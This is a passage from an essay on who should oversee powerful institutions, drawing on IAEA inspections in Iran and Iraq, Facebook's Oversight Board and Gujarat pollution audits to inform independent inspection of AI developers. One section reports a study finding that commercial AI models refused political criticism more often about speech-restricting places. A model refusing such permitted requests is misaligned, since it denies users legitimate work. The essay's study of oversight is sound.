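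Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, conceded that the agreement "formally permitted" the withdrawals, but condemned them as "disproportionate and unprecedented". Two months later he called them a "very serious blow" (Reuters, *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says*, 2023). In June 2024, almost nine months after the withdrawals, the Board asked Iran to reverse them. By that November Iran was using its veto as a bargaining chip, and days before another vote critical of Iran, it offered to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors.

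### Iran since June 2025

Since June 2025 the dispute has been about the agency rather than individual inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the sequence of events. The Board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States bombed three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

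In Cairo that September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for new inspections. Iran ended the agreement in November, after the Board passed another resolution. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported that the foreign minister said the resolution had disrupted cooperation. It also reported that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement before then.

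The agency continued some inspections. It had made about a dozen by early November 2025, none at the bombed sites of Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, as Reuters' *IAEA urges Iran to step up cooperation* (2025) reported. By February 2026 inspectors had visited each undamaged facility at least once, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Between then and mid-November, the agency inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities. The agency does not know the exact location of one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants.

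The most serious gap concerns uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the first attacks began, and cannot say where it is now. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should normally check such material every month. For highly enriched uranium, the agency treats 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Iran's stock therefore contained up to

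440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities,

which fits Grossi's warning that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

In November, Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep its findings confidential (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). The agency suggested that inspectors could return in "incremental steps", in the words of Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

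The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in a statement to the Board in September that no circumstances allow a country to suspend its safeguards (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Grossi similarly told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November the four countries accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

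Iran's legal position looks weak, but its fear is understandable, since one of the governments demanding inspections has twice bombed the country. Inspectors would record where the surviving uranium is. An inspected party has little reason to cooperate if it expects an enemy to use the findings, however honest the inspectors are.

A legal duty to admit inspectors has therefore not been enough to get them in, but it has at least made the refusal public. Every quarter the agency reports which sites it could not visit and how much material it cannot account for. No one publishes a similar report on AI developers that turn evaluators away.

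### Two inspectorates for Iraq

Iraq shows what can happen when governments supply the inspectors. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking the material Iraq had declared. Von Knebel observes that Iraq was, in theory, fully compliant by the standards of 1990. After the war, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme.

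Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and usually kept paying them. This let UNSCOM start quickly, with specialists who had worked on weapons and whom few other employers could have supplied. It went on to supervise the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. In 1995 it got Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied for four years.

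But an expert lent to an inspection team also works for the government that lent them. Iraq accused the American inspectors of spying and expelled them in November 1997. Two months later it blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine, complaining that the team had too many Americans and Britons. Early in 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. Some of the eavesdropping did serve the inspections, because UNSCOM had wanted intercepted messages to learn where Iraq was hiding weapons. The revelation still supported a charge that Iraq had been making for years. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

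The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, UNMOVIC. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's first nominee for chairman was Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM for six years, but Russia, China and France objected. The Council then accepted Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA.

UNMOVIC's inspectors worked for the UN and were not allowed to take instructions from their own governments. The UN paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue. Governments could pass intelligence to UNMOVIC but would get none in return.

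UNMOVIC lost some expertise as a result, because many of UNSCOM's specialists did not move to the new body. American critics complained that their replacements were inexperienced. UNMOVIC ran training courses to make up for this, and it had plenty of time for them because Iraq did not let its inspectors in until November 2002.

In less than four months, UNMOVIC's inspectors made 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no one had inspected before. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, though Blix told the Council that Iraq had left many questions unanswered. After the invasion of March 2003, a much larger American-led search found no stockpiles either. UNMOVIC's inspectors may have had less experience than UNSCOM's, but their findings were more accurate than those of several governments' intelligence agencies.

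Iraq did not trust UNSCOM because it was too close to Washington. Iraq gave UNMOVIC better access, but the threat of invasion probably had more to do with this than the staffing rules. The American government was not reassured by the change of staff because it considered UNMOVIC too independent. In his memoir *Disarming Iraq* (2004), Blix recalled Vice President Dick Cheney telling him that the United States was ready to discredit the inspections.

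Elon Musk's plan for rival AI companies to test one another's models would repeat UNSCOM's design. A specialist paid by xAI to examine a Google model would have two employers, and Google could not be sure what information went back to xAI. An AI inspectorate could adopt Blix's rule for intelligence and accept tips from rivals and whistleblowers without telling them what it found.

### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

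OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. They imagined an international authority that could inspect systems, restrict how companies used them and require audits. One of the four possible designs in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, is a body that sets standards and monitors compliance.

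Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed a different model, closer to aviation's, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries' regulation of AI, and national regulators would regulate the companies. Certified countries could then refuse to trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Governments might accept this more easily, but critics who distrust a national regulator would still have to rely on the inspectors it chose.

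These proposals would need to copy or replace three features of the nuclear system: a veto that applies only to individuals, a standing staff with shared funding, and agreement on what to measure.

AI developers have a much stronger veto than Iran does, because they can legally turn away a whole institution. A developer could give this up by contract, promising to admit whichever evaluator an independent board sent and keeping only the right to object to specific individuals.

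This would be a sensible way to handle personal conflicts of interest without excluding an entire organisation, but the nuclear rule lets only the inspected side object to a designation. If METR wanted to send the investigator married to Paul Christiano back to OpenAI, the company would have less reason to object than its critics would. Other governments at least have representatives on the Board that approves the IAEA's inspectors. Critics of AI companies would need seats on a similar board, or their own right to object.

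Refusals also do more damage when few people are qualified. OpenAI could have removed a third of METR and Redwood's Hugging Face team by rejecting one person. A fixed limit on refusals, like the strikes parties get when choosing an arbitrator from a list, would be safer than the IAEA's vague rule about refusals that impede inspections.

The IAEA's member countries fund its inspections through a common budget, and safeguards took 39% of it in 2020, according to von Knebel. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the agency and the government each pay their own costs, and the agency pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request. A government that dislikes a report cannot take away the inspectors' salaries, although a large contributor such as the United States could pressure the whole agency.

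AI oversight has parts of this arrangement. The British and American governments have publicly funded evaluation bodies with their own staff, but each answers to one government and depends largely on developers' cooperation. METR also has its own staff, but it relies on donors. No AI inspectorate has both a permanent staff and funding from a broad group of countries or companies that no single member can withdraw.

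**Something to measure.** The IAEA has the biggest advantage here. Its inspectors mainly check amounts of nuclear material, and their technical conclusion is a figure for how much is unaccounted for in a given area and period, with a margin of error. Even the maximum amount of routine inspection comes from a formula. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the limit in inspector-days a year is

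30 × √*E*,

where *E* is the amount of material in "effective kilograms". For highly enriched uranium, this is its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment. If one plant held all of Iran's 60% uranium, *E* would be 440.9 × 0.6², or about 159, and the formula would give about 378 days. The agreement also sets the limit for such plants at no less than one and a half inspector-years, or 450 days, so the higher figure would apply. No such formula entitled the investigators at OpenAI to more than the two days first planned.

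Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors could monitor training through these chips. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of part of the model it was training, and developers would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would check the saved copies from a sample of chips against those records. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a secret data centre. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker argued that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than the nuclear verification countries have already managed.

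Others doubt that computing power measures the right thing. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because developers keep finding ways to get better results from less computing power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model's safety depends on who uses it, for what, and with which protections, so it cannot be determined by examining the model alone.

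These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different jobs. Inspectors who count chips could check whether a country had kept to a limit on training, but not whether a model would attack another company's computers or whether its developer had ignored warnings from staff. Most of the arguments about METR concern questions like the last two, which depend more on the arbiter's judgement and so give people more reason to care who the arbiter is. Nuclear inspectors must also use judgement when they look for undeclared activities, but they start from an agreed count.

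AI developers could adopt one rule from the Additional Protocol without waiting for a treaty. A government can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, such as by limiting what inspectors see at a site, but the restrictions must not prevent the agency from giving credible assurance that nothing is hidden there. Unlike the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, a contract based on this rule would let a company protect a trade secret only if investigators could still check and support their conclusions in some other way.

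The IAEA's rules on publication are a worse model. Its November report on Iran was confidential, and the public learned its contents because journalists saw a copy. Critics who suspect an AI evaluator of being too close to a developer would hardly accept findings they could read only through a leak.

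## How Facebook's Oversight Board was chosen

Facebook's Oversight Board decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram. Unlike the IAEA, it publishes its findings, and the company cannot dismiss its members or overrule their decision on a post. No other technology company has gone as far in creating an outside arbiter of its own conduct. But Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, chose some of the first members and helped choose the rest, and many of its critics never accepted them.

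### The consultation

In January 2018, Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, wrote a memo proposing a "Facebook Supreme Court". He gave it to his friend Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's second-in-command, who passed it to Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg announced the plan that November, and the first hard question he listed was how to select the members. Facebook let Kate Klonick, a legal scholar, watch the team that had to work that out. She took no money from the company, and her 2020 paper, *The Facebook Oversight Board*, is the fullest account of the team's work.

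In the first half of 2019 Facebook held workshops in Singapore, Delhi, Nairobi, Mexico City, New York and Berlin, and smaller meetings elsewhere. The events drew 650 people from 88 countries, and another 1,206 people answered an online questionnaire. Nearly everyone (95%) wanted the board to be able to recommend changes to Facebook's policies, but they agreed on little else. Human rights scholars thought the board needed human rights scholars, lawyers wanted lawyers or judges, and engineers wanted people with deep technical knowledge.

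Facebook also used the workshops to look for potential board members. Participants judged two imaginary cases while a Facebook employee watched for people who listened well and could handle hostile opinions. They voted before and after the discussion, so Facebook could see who had changed their mind. Klonick (2021) recounted in *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court* that all 43 guests at the New York workshop had signed nondisclosure agreements. The workshops were a sensible way to find thoughtful judges, but they were less likely to find people whom Facebook's opponents would trust, because Facebook chose the guests and assessed them.

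Klonick describes the problem the team kept running into as "selecting the selectors". If Facebook picked the whole board, nobody would think it independent. If Facebook picked a committee to choose the board, people would have the same doubts about the committee. A public vote seemed unworkable across so many languages and cultures. In Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), the company agreed that it should not name everyone alone, and settled on this sequence:

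1. Facebook chooses the co-chairs.
2. Facebook and the co-chairs together choose the rest of the first members.
3. Trustees formally appoint them all. Facebook appoints the trustees.
4. After that, a committee of the board chooses new members. Facebook may suggest names, but so may anyone else.

At a workshop on the draft that August, some outside experts warned that people tend to pick others like themselves. If they were right, the first step would influence all the later ones.

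### The first twenty members

Facebook announced 20 members in May 2020. Computer Weekly's *Facebook announces oversight board members* named the four co-chairs: the American law professors Jamal Greene and Michael McConnell, the Colombian lawyer Catalina Botero-Marino, and Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark. According to the Oversight Board's *Announcing the First Members of the Oversight Board*, Facebook led their recruitment with help from professional recruiters, and a law firm helped run a website where anyone could nominate a candidate. The co-chairs then worked with Facebook to interview and approve the other 16.

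Facebook put a lot of work into choosing the board. Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of *The Guardian* and one of the 16, had heard that it took more than 2,000 conversations (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Why I'm joining Facebook's Oversight Board*).

Facebook also stayed involved for longer than it had planned. The team had expected the board to choose later members largely on its own. Klonick found that, because of delays and the difficulty of finding people, Facebook would remain active in the next round of selection too, a role the charter does not mention. The company withdrew in 2023. By then, 17 of the members appointed in 2020 were starting second terms, as the board explained in *Updates on Oversight Board Membership*. Meta had no part in those renewals. The board also decided that it worked best with 26 members instead of the 40 Facebook had planned, and told Meta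 so.

### What the safeguards left with the company

In 2019 Facebook gave $130 million to a trust to fund the board, enough for about six years, and gave up any right to take the money back. The trust funds a separate company that pays the members and staff. This arrangement was a compromise between two simpler options Facebook had considered. Annual payments would have given it a regular opportunity to punish decisions it disliked, while a permanent endowment would have ended the board's dependence on Facebook but tied up the money even if the board failed.

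Members serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of three. Their pay cannot depend on how they decide. Trustees can remove a member only for breaking the board's code of conduct, and the bylaws (the board's more detailed rules) also require a two-thirds vote of the board. The board cannot include current or former Facebook employees or anyone involved in a lawsuit with the company.

These are strong protections for people already on the board. The Oversight Board's charter (2023) and Klonick's account of the founding documents show that the company kept a lot of control over other matters.

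| | What the board controls | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Choice of new members since 2023; most of the removal process | Choice of the first co-chairs; a share in choosing the other early members; choice of the trustees |
| Money | Each grant, once the trust has it | Whether to make another grant, how large, and when |
| Scope | Which eligible cases to hear | Which kinds of case are eligible |
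| Effect | A binding decision on each post | Whether to follow recommendations, and whether to treat similar posts the same way |
| Publication | Its decisions and reasoning | Whether members may disclose its confidential information |
| Rules | A veto over changes to the charter | The same veto, and the content policies that the board interprets |

The charter had implied that users could appeal both when Facebook removed their posts and when it refused to remove someone else's. When the board began work, however, only the first kind of appeal was possible, so people being harassed on Facebook could not ask the board to have the posts removed. Only Facebook could change this part of the bylaws, after consulting the board and the trustees. It opened the second kind of appeal in April 2021.

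### Who rejected the board

Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020) predicted that people would criticise the membership, and several groups did. American conservatives objected to Pamela Karlan, a law professor who had testified in favour of impeaching President Trump. According to Klonick's reporting, Trump contacted Zuckerberg to complain about one of the appointees. Palestinian groups objected to Emi Palmor, who had run Israel's justice ministry while one of its units was asking Facebook to remove Palestinian posts. Commentators in Egypt and the Gulf states objected to Tawakkol Karman, a Yemeni winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, over her past ties to a party close to the Muslim Brotherhood.

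Others thought the board was too American. Five of its 20 members were from the United States, but 95% of users live elsewhere, according to *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who later co-chaired the board.

None of the objectors could strike a name before the announcement. If they could have, they would probably have removed Karlan, Palmor and Karman, and the board would have started with fewer enemies. It would also have lost three people whose views were well known. A board of 20 can tolerate a few members whom somebody strongly dislikes more easily than a panel of three can. Facebook tried to balance its choices, for example by including McConnell, a former judge appointed by a Republican president. But balance is a weak substitute for consent, since each side noticed the appointee it disliked and gave Facebook little credit for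 the others.

Other critics cared less about who the members were. Douek (2019), in *Facebook's "Oversight Board"*, pointed out that the board would hear too few cases to give most users a fair hearing. Klonick recorded the suspicion that Facebook wanted a scapegoat for unpopular decisions, or a display of self-control that would keep governments from regulating it. In *Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020), the American campaign group Accountable Tech attacked Facebook's slowness, since the board was still months from hearing a case. Current Affairs, in *Why We Should All Fear Facebook's Oversight Board* (2021), objected to the board as a form of private government.

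The best-organised protest came from a self-appointed group, the "Real Facebook Oversight Board", which the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr and others launched in September 2020. Its members included the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, the heads of several American civil rights groups, and Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook who had turned against the company. The group had no power over Facebook, but wanted it to act on election lies and incitement before the American vote that November. The official board would not be ready in time to help.

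Facebook would have struggled to satisfy this group through better appointments, because some of the people who rejected the board objected to the job it was given. Even if Ressa and Zuboff had been on the official board, the bylaws would have limited them to deciding whether Facebook should restore individual posts. They could not have ordered changes to the system that chose which posts people saw.

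### The Trump case

The official board started hearing cases in October 2020 and published its first five decisions in January 2021. It overturned Facebook in four of them.

Facebook had already sent the board a much harder case. It had suspended Trump indefinitely on 7 January, the day after his supporters attacked the Capitol, and two weeks later it asked the board whether that was right. To people who thought the board was there to take the blame, this looked like the obvious time for it to do so, because whichever way the board ruled, Facebook could say that someone else had decided.

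On 5 May the board agreed that Trump's posts had broken the rules and that Facebook had been right to suspend him. But Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspension, and the board refused to invent a justification for it. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and wrote that by applying a vague one and then asking the board to settle the matter, Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities". In June Facebook set the suspension at two years, and it let Trump back in early 2023.

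This is good evidence that people Facebook chose could rule against it in a case it cared about, because a board that wanted to please the company would have accepted the decision it was offered.

The Trump case is weaker evidence that the board could investigate Facebook itself. Facebook refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether the design of its news feed had made Trump's posts more visible. The board also recommended a full review of how Facebook might have contributed to false claims of election fraud and to the violence of 6 January. Facebook agreed to carry out 15 of the board's 19 recommendations in full, but this was not one of them. As in the OpenAI investigation five years later, the company accepted outside judgement of a particular event but did not open most of its own conduct to examination.

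The decision also failed to win over those who had rejected the board. Republican politicians condemned it for keeping Trump off Facebook. The Real Facebook Oversight Board accused the board of trying to have it both ways.

### Cases and recommendations

By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part". Yoshino and Lemos are both board members, and the percentage is the board's own figure. It also counts a small concession the same as a complete reform, so it probably overstates the board's influence on the questions Meta cared about most.

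Some of the changes are real, though modest. Meta reported in its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that it now tells users more often when it has removed a post after a government complaint about local law. Over one year, the rate of these notices rose 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

As Douek had expected, the board decides very few cases compared with the number of appeals it receives. In 2023 users sent it about 400,000 appeals, and it decided 53 cases. The board tries to make up for this by choosing cases that could affect many others. But when Meta finds identical posts in a similar context, the charter only requires Meta to consider whether it is feasible to apply the board's decision to them.

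The board can order Meta to remove a post, but it can only recommend that Meta suspend an account, as a case from Cambodia shows. In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened to have his opponents beaten, and Meta complied. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Within days, Cambodia's government barred 22 board members from the country. In August Meta declined to suspend the accounts.

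Palmor's membership did not stop the board from taking up the subject her critics cared about. In September 2021 it concluded that Facebook had been wrong to remove a post sharing Al Jazeera news about Hamas's military wing. It recommended that someone unconnected with either side of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict examine how Facebook treated posts in Arabic and Hebrew. Facebook's parent company hired a consultancy, which found in 2022 that the company's actions had harmed the rights of Palestinian users. But outsiders cannot tell what part Palmor played, because the board does not name the members who sit on a case. Anonymity protects members from threats, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for bias, as researchers have done with arbitrators.

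The board also depends on Meta for facts. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Facebook exempted millions of prominent accounts from its normal enforcement. During the Trump case, Facebook had told the board that this system affected only a small number of decisions. The board complained publicly that the company had not been fully forthcoming. With a legal right to the company's records, the board might have learned the extent of the exemptions before the newspaper reported it.

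### Policy changes in 2025 and the board's money

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections, and would loosen its rules on hateful speech. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that Meta had not asked for the board's advice. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over his suspension.

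The board at first welcomed the plan to revise fact-checking. A coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and others urged the board's members to resign together, saying Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight". The members stayed, and in April they made 17 recommendations and criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and publishing no evidence that it had first studied their effect on human rights.

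The members had a reasonable case for staying, since resignation would have ended the only binding outside check on Meta's decisions. But the episode showed the main weakness of an advisory role. Meta could consult the board on individual posts while rewriting the policies the board used to judge them.

Something similar happened in 2026. In March the board warned that introducing Community Notes worldwide could put human rights at risk. By September Meta was testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, possibly to replace fact-checkers there. In a public statement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) argued that Community Notes was not enough on its own and asked Meta to keep fact-checkers alongside it, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

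Meanwhile, the board's funding was becoming less certain. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, Meta followed its first $130 million with promises of $150 million in 2022 and, in 2024, at least $30 million a year for three years. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had since made significant cuts, planned more for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. It was also sending the board fewer cases and questions. In May 2026, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced that Meta had committed money through 2028, again to be paid into the irrevocable trust. But Quartz (2026) relayed a report that Meta had transferred only half of the smaller instalment for 2028 while the two sides discussed the board's future.

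An irrevocable grant protects a board less as the money is spent. Members can offend the company freely when they have six years of funding, but with one year left they have to think about the next grant, and their staff have to think about finding other jobs. The trust therefore postponed the board's financial dependence on Meta without ending it. By July 2026 the board had 20 members, half the number Facebook originally planned.

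Dwindling funds have visibly left the board with fewer people, but nothing suggests that they have made it gentler on Meta. In June 2026 it criticised the company's rules for banning accounts, a subject that had been outside its scope at launch (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). In September it called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

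### An attempt to oversee AI companies

The board has been looking for work beyond Meta, and AI companies are the obvious candidates. On 16 July 2026 it published a study of ten commercial AI models from six providers. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026) lists Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Meta itself among the providers. When researchers asked for political criticism, the models refused an average of 34% of requests about places that restrict speech and 14% about places that protect it better, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. The board called this "censorship by proxy", because a restrictive government's laws seemed to affect what people in other countries could get a model to write.

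The board needed no company's permission for this study, since anyone can put questions to a commercial model, but a formal role at another company would require permission. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* reported that the board had taken steps towards working with other companies and that Meta had so far declined to go ahead. Meta's power to hold this up may come from the founding documents. Klonick noted in 2020 that the trustees could set up new organisations, but only with Facebook's consent. The board therefore apparently needs Meta's approval to seek other income that might make it less dependent on Meta.

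Board members have promoted their model to AI companies anyway. Yoshino and Lemos recommend irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, members from around the world, and published reasons for each decision. Suzanne Nossel, another member, drew on her experience for *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026). On 1 October the board published an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to a summary by Sina Finance (2026), any overseer must have diverse members and be independent of the companies it oversees.

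Yoshino and Lemos know the subject better than almost anyone, but they belong to an institution that needs new clients. They want an oversight body to control its own membership but do not explain who should choose the first members, which was the question Facebook found hardest.

Some of the board's success may not transfer to AI. Obeying a binding decision about one post costs Meta almost nothing, so its years of obedience are weak evidence that an AI company would obey an order to delay a model worth billions of dollars. Readers can also usually judge whether the board was right about a post, because its decisions describe the post, but an AI safety arbiter would often have to rely on evidence that the company keeps secret.

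### Can later independence repair the first choice?

As with arbitrators, a founder's choice of members could bias a board because the members feel loyal to whoever picked them or because they already shared that person's outlook.

The safeguards deal fairly well with the risk of loyalty to Meta. Meta could not dismiss members, and their pay did not depend on how they ruled, so they had little to gain from pleasing it. The board reversed Meta's decisions in four of its first five cases, which suggests that members understood this from the start.

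The members' outlook is harder to correct, because the safeguards that protect their independence also keep Facebook's picks in place. The 17 original members whose terms the board renewed in 2023 filled nearly two-thirds of its 26 seats, and most of the others had joined while Facebook still helped select members. Original members who serve all three terms can stay until 2029, after Meta's current funding commitment runs out. These members also chose their successors. If people tend to pick others like themselves, Facebook's preferences could last well beyond its formal role in selection, even if the company never intervened again.

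It is hard to prove whether they did. The board has consistently treated online speech as a problem to be solved with better rules, fairer procedures and respect for human rights. That outlook suits a company that wants to keep its business model, and someone who thinks Facebook should be broken up would probably not have done well at the workshops. But human rights lawyers, who already tend to think this way, would have been strong candidates under almost any selection method.

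Criticism of the board changed after 2020, when people objected to who was on it. In 2025, a coalition wrote to the board asking its members to resign in protest, which makes sense only if they had reputations of their own that Meta would not want to lose. The critics were not all the same people, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. It suggests that four years of published decisions had made the members seem less loyal to Facebook, and that the board's lack of power had become the bigger complaint.

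Becoming independent later can therefore earn a board much of the trust it lacked at first, but slowly. Facebook took three years to leave the selection process, and the board took about as long to build a substantial record. An investigator with six days on site has no time to earn trust this way. An AI company that sets up a permanent body could wait, but its critics would have to put up with the company's choices in the meantime, as they have with Anthropic's trust, whose first members the company also chose.

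Facebook could have avoided some of the problem at the start by handing the choice of members to an existing institution that it did not run, as parties to an arbitration do with the Secretary-General in The Hague. Its team rejected a selection committee because Facebook would have had to choose the committee. Facebook would have had to choose the institution too, but it would have had much less control over the names. It could also have let civil rights and press freedom groups choose two of the four co-chairs, which would have affected the whole board because the co-chairs helped choose the other members.

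Limiting the original members' terms would have helped even if Facebook had still chosen those members itself. The charter could have given them a single term, with some leaving after two years and others after four so that the board did not lose all its experience at once. All of them would then have left by 2024, and critics would have known the date in advance.

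## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the effect of who pays

Meta could not dismiss the members of its Oversight Board, but it could decide whether to renew the board's funding. Critics usually have to guess whether such funding affects an overseer's findings. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers measured the effect by comparing auditors' reports on factory pollution with repeat measurements at the same factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors often reported illegal pollution as legal when factories chose and paid them, and did so much less often when someone else chose them, paid them and checked their work.

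### Audits before the experiment

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outsider, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the experiment. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and to the state's pollution control board.

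Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, and the court tried to limit the conflict of interest this created. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could withdraw an auditor's certificate for inaccurate reports. The White House accord on AI has no such rules.

Prices suggest that the safeguards achieved little. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Factories paid 24,000 rupees on average, and some auditors and factory managers said a report could cost as little as 10,000. An auditor who did the work properly would have lost about 16,000 rupees on an average job, so some were presumably skipping measurements and making up numbers. The board considered the reports too unreliable to act on. Factory owners then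 asked the court to abolish the audits, partly because the board was not acting on them.

### A different way to hire auditors

The researchers worked with the board on 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They assigned 233 factories at random to a new system for two years, and the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

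1. The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges were not allowed to audit factories of this class themselves, so they were not competing with the auditors.
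4. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's for each pollutant and divided the result by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, a measure of how much those readings varied. They averaged the results for water and for air separately, then combined them:

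score = (water average + air average) ÷ 2.

An auditor whose readings matched the college's exactly scored zero, and one who reported too little pollution had a negative score.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories under the old system. The auditors there did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

### False reports

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, while the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a made-up number would keep the factory out of trouble without looking suspiciously low.

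| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

The colleges also found more factories with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying only to please a client had no reason to hide a very good result, but making up a reading just below the limit cost less than taking a real one.

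The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors do not explain the improvement, because 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the second year, and the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading under the new system. This matters for AI because much of the argument over METR has been about its people, whereas in Gujarat the honesty of the same firms' reports depended on how they were hired, paid and checked.

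### What the factories did about it

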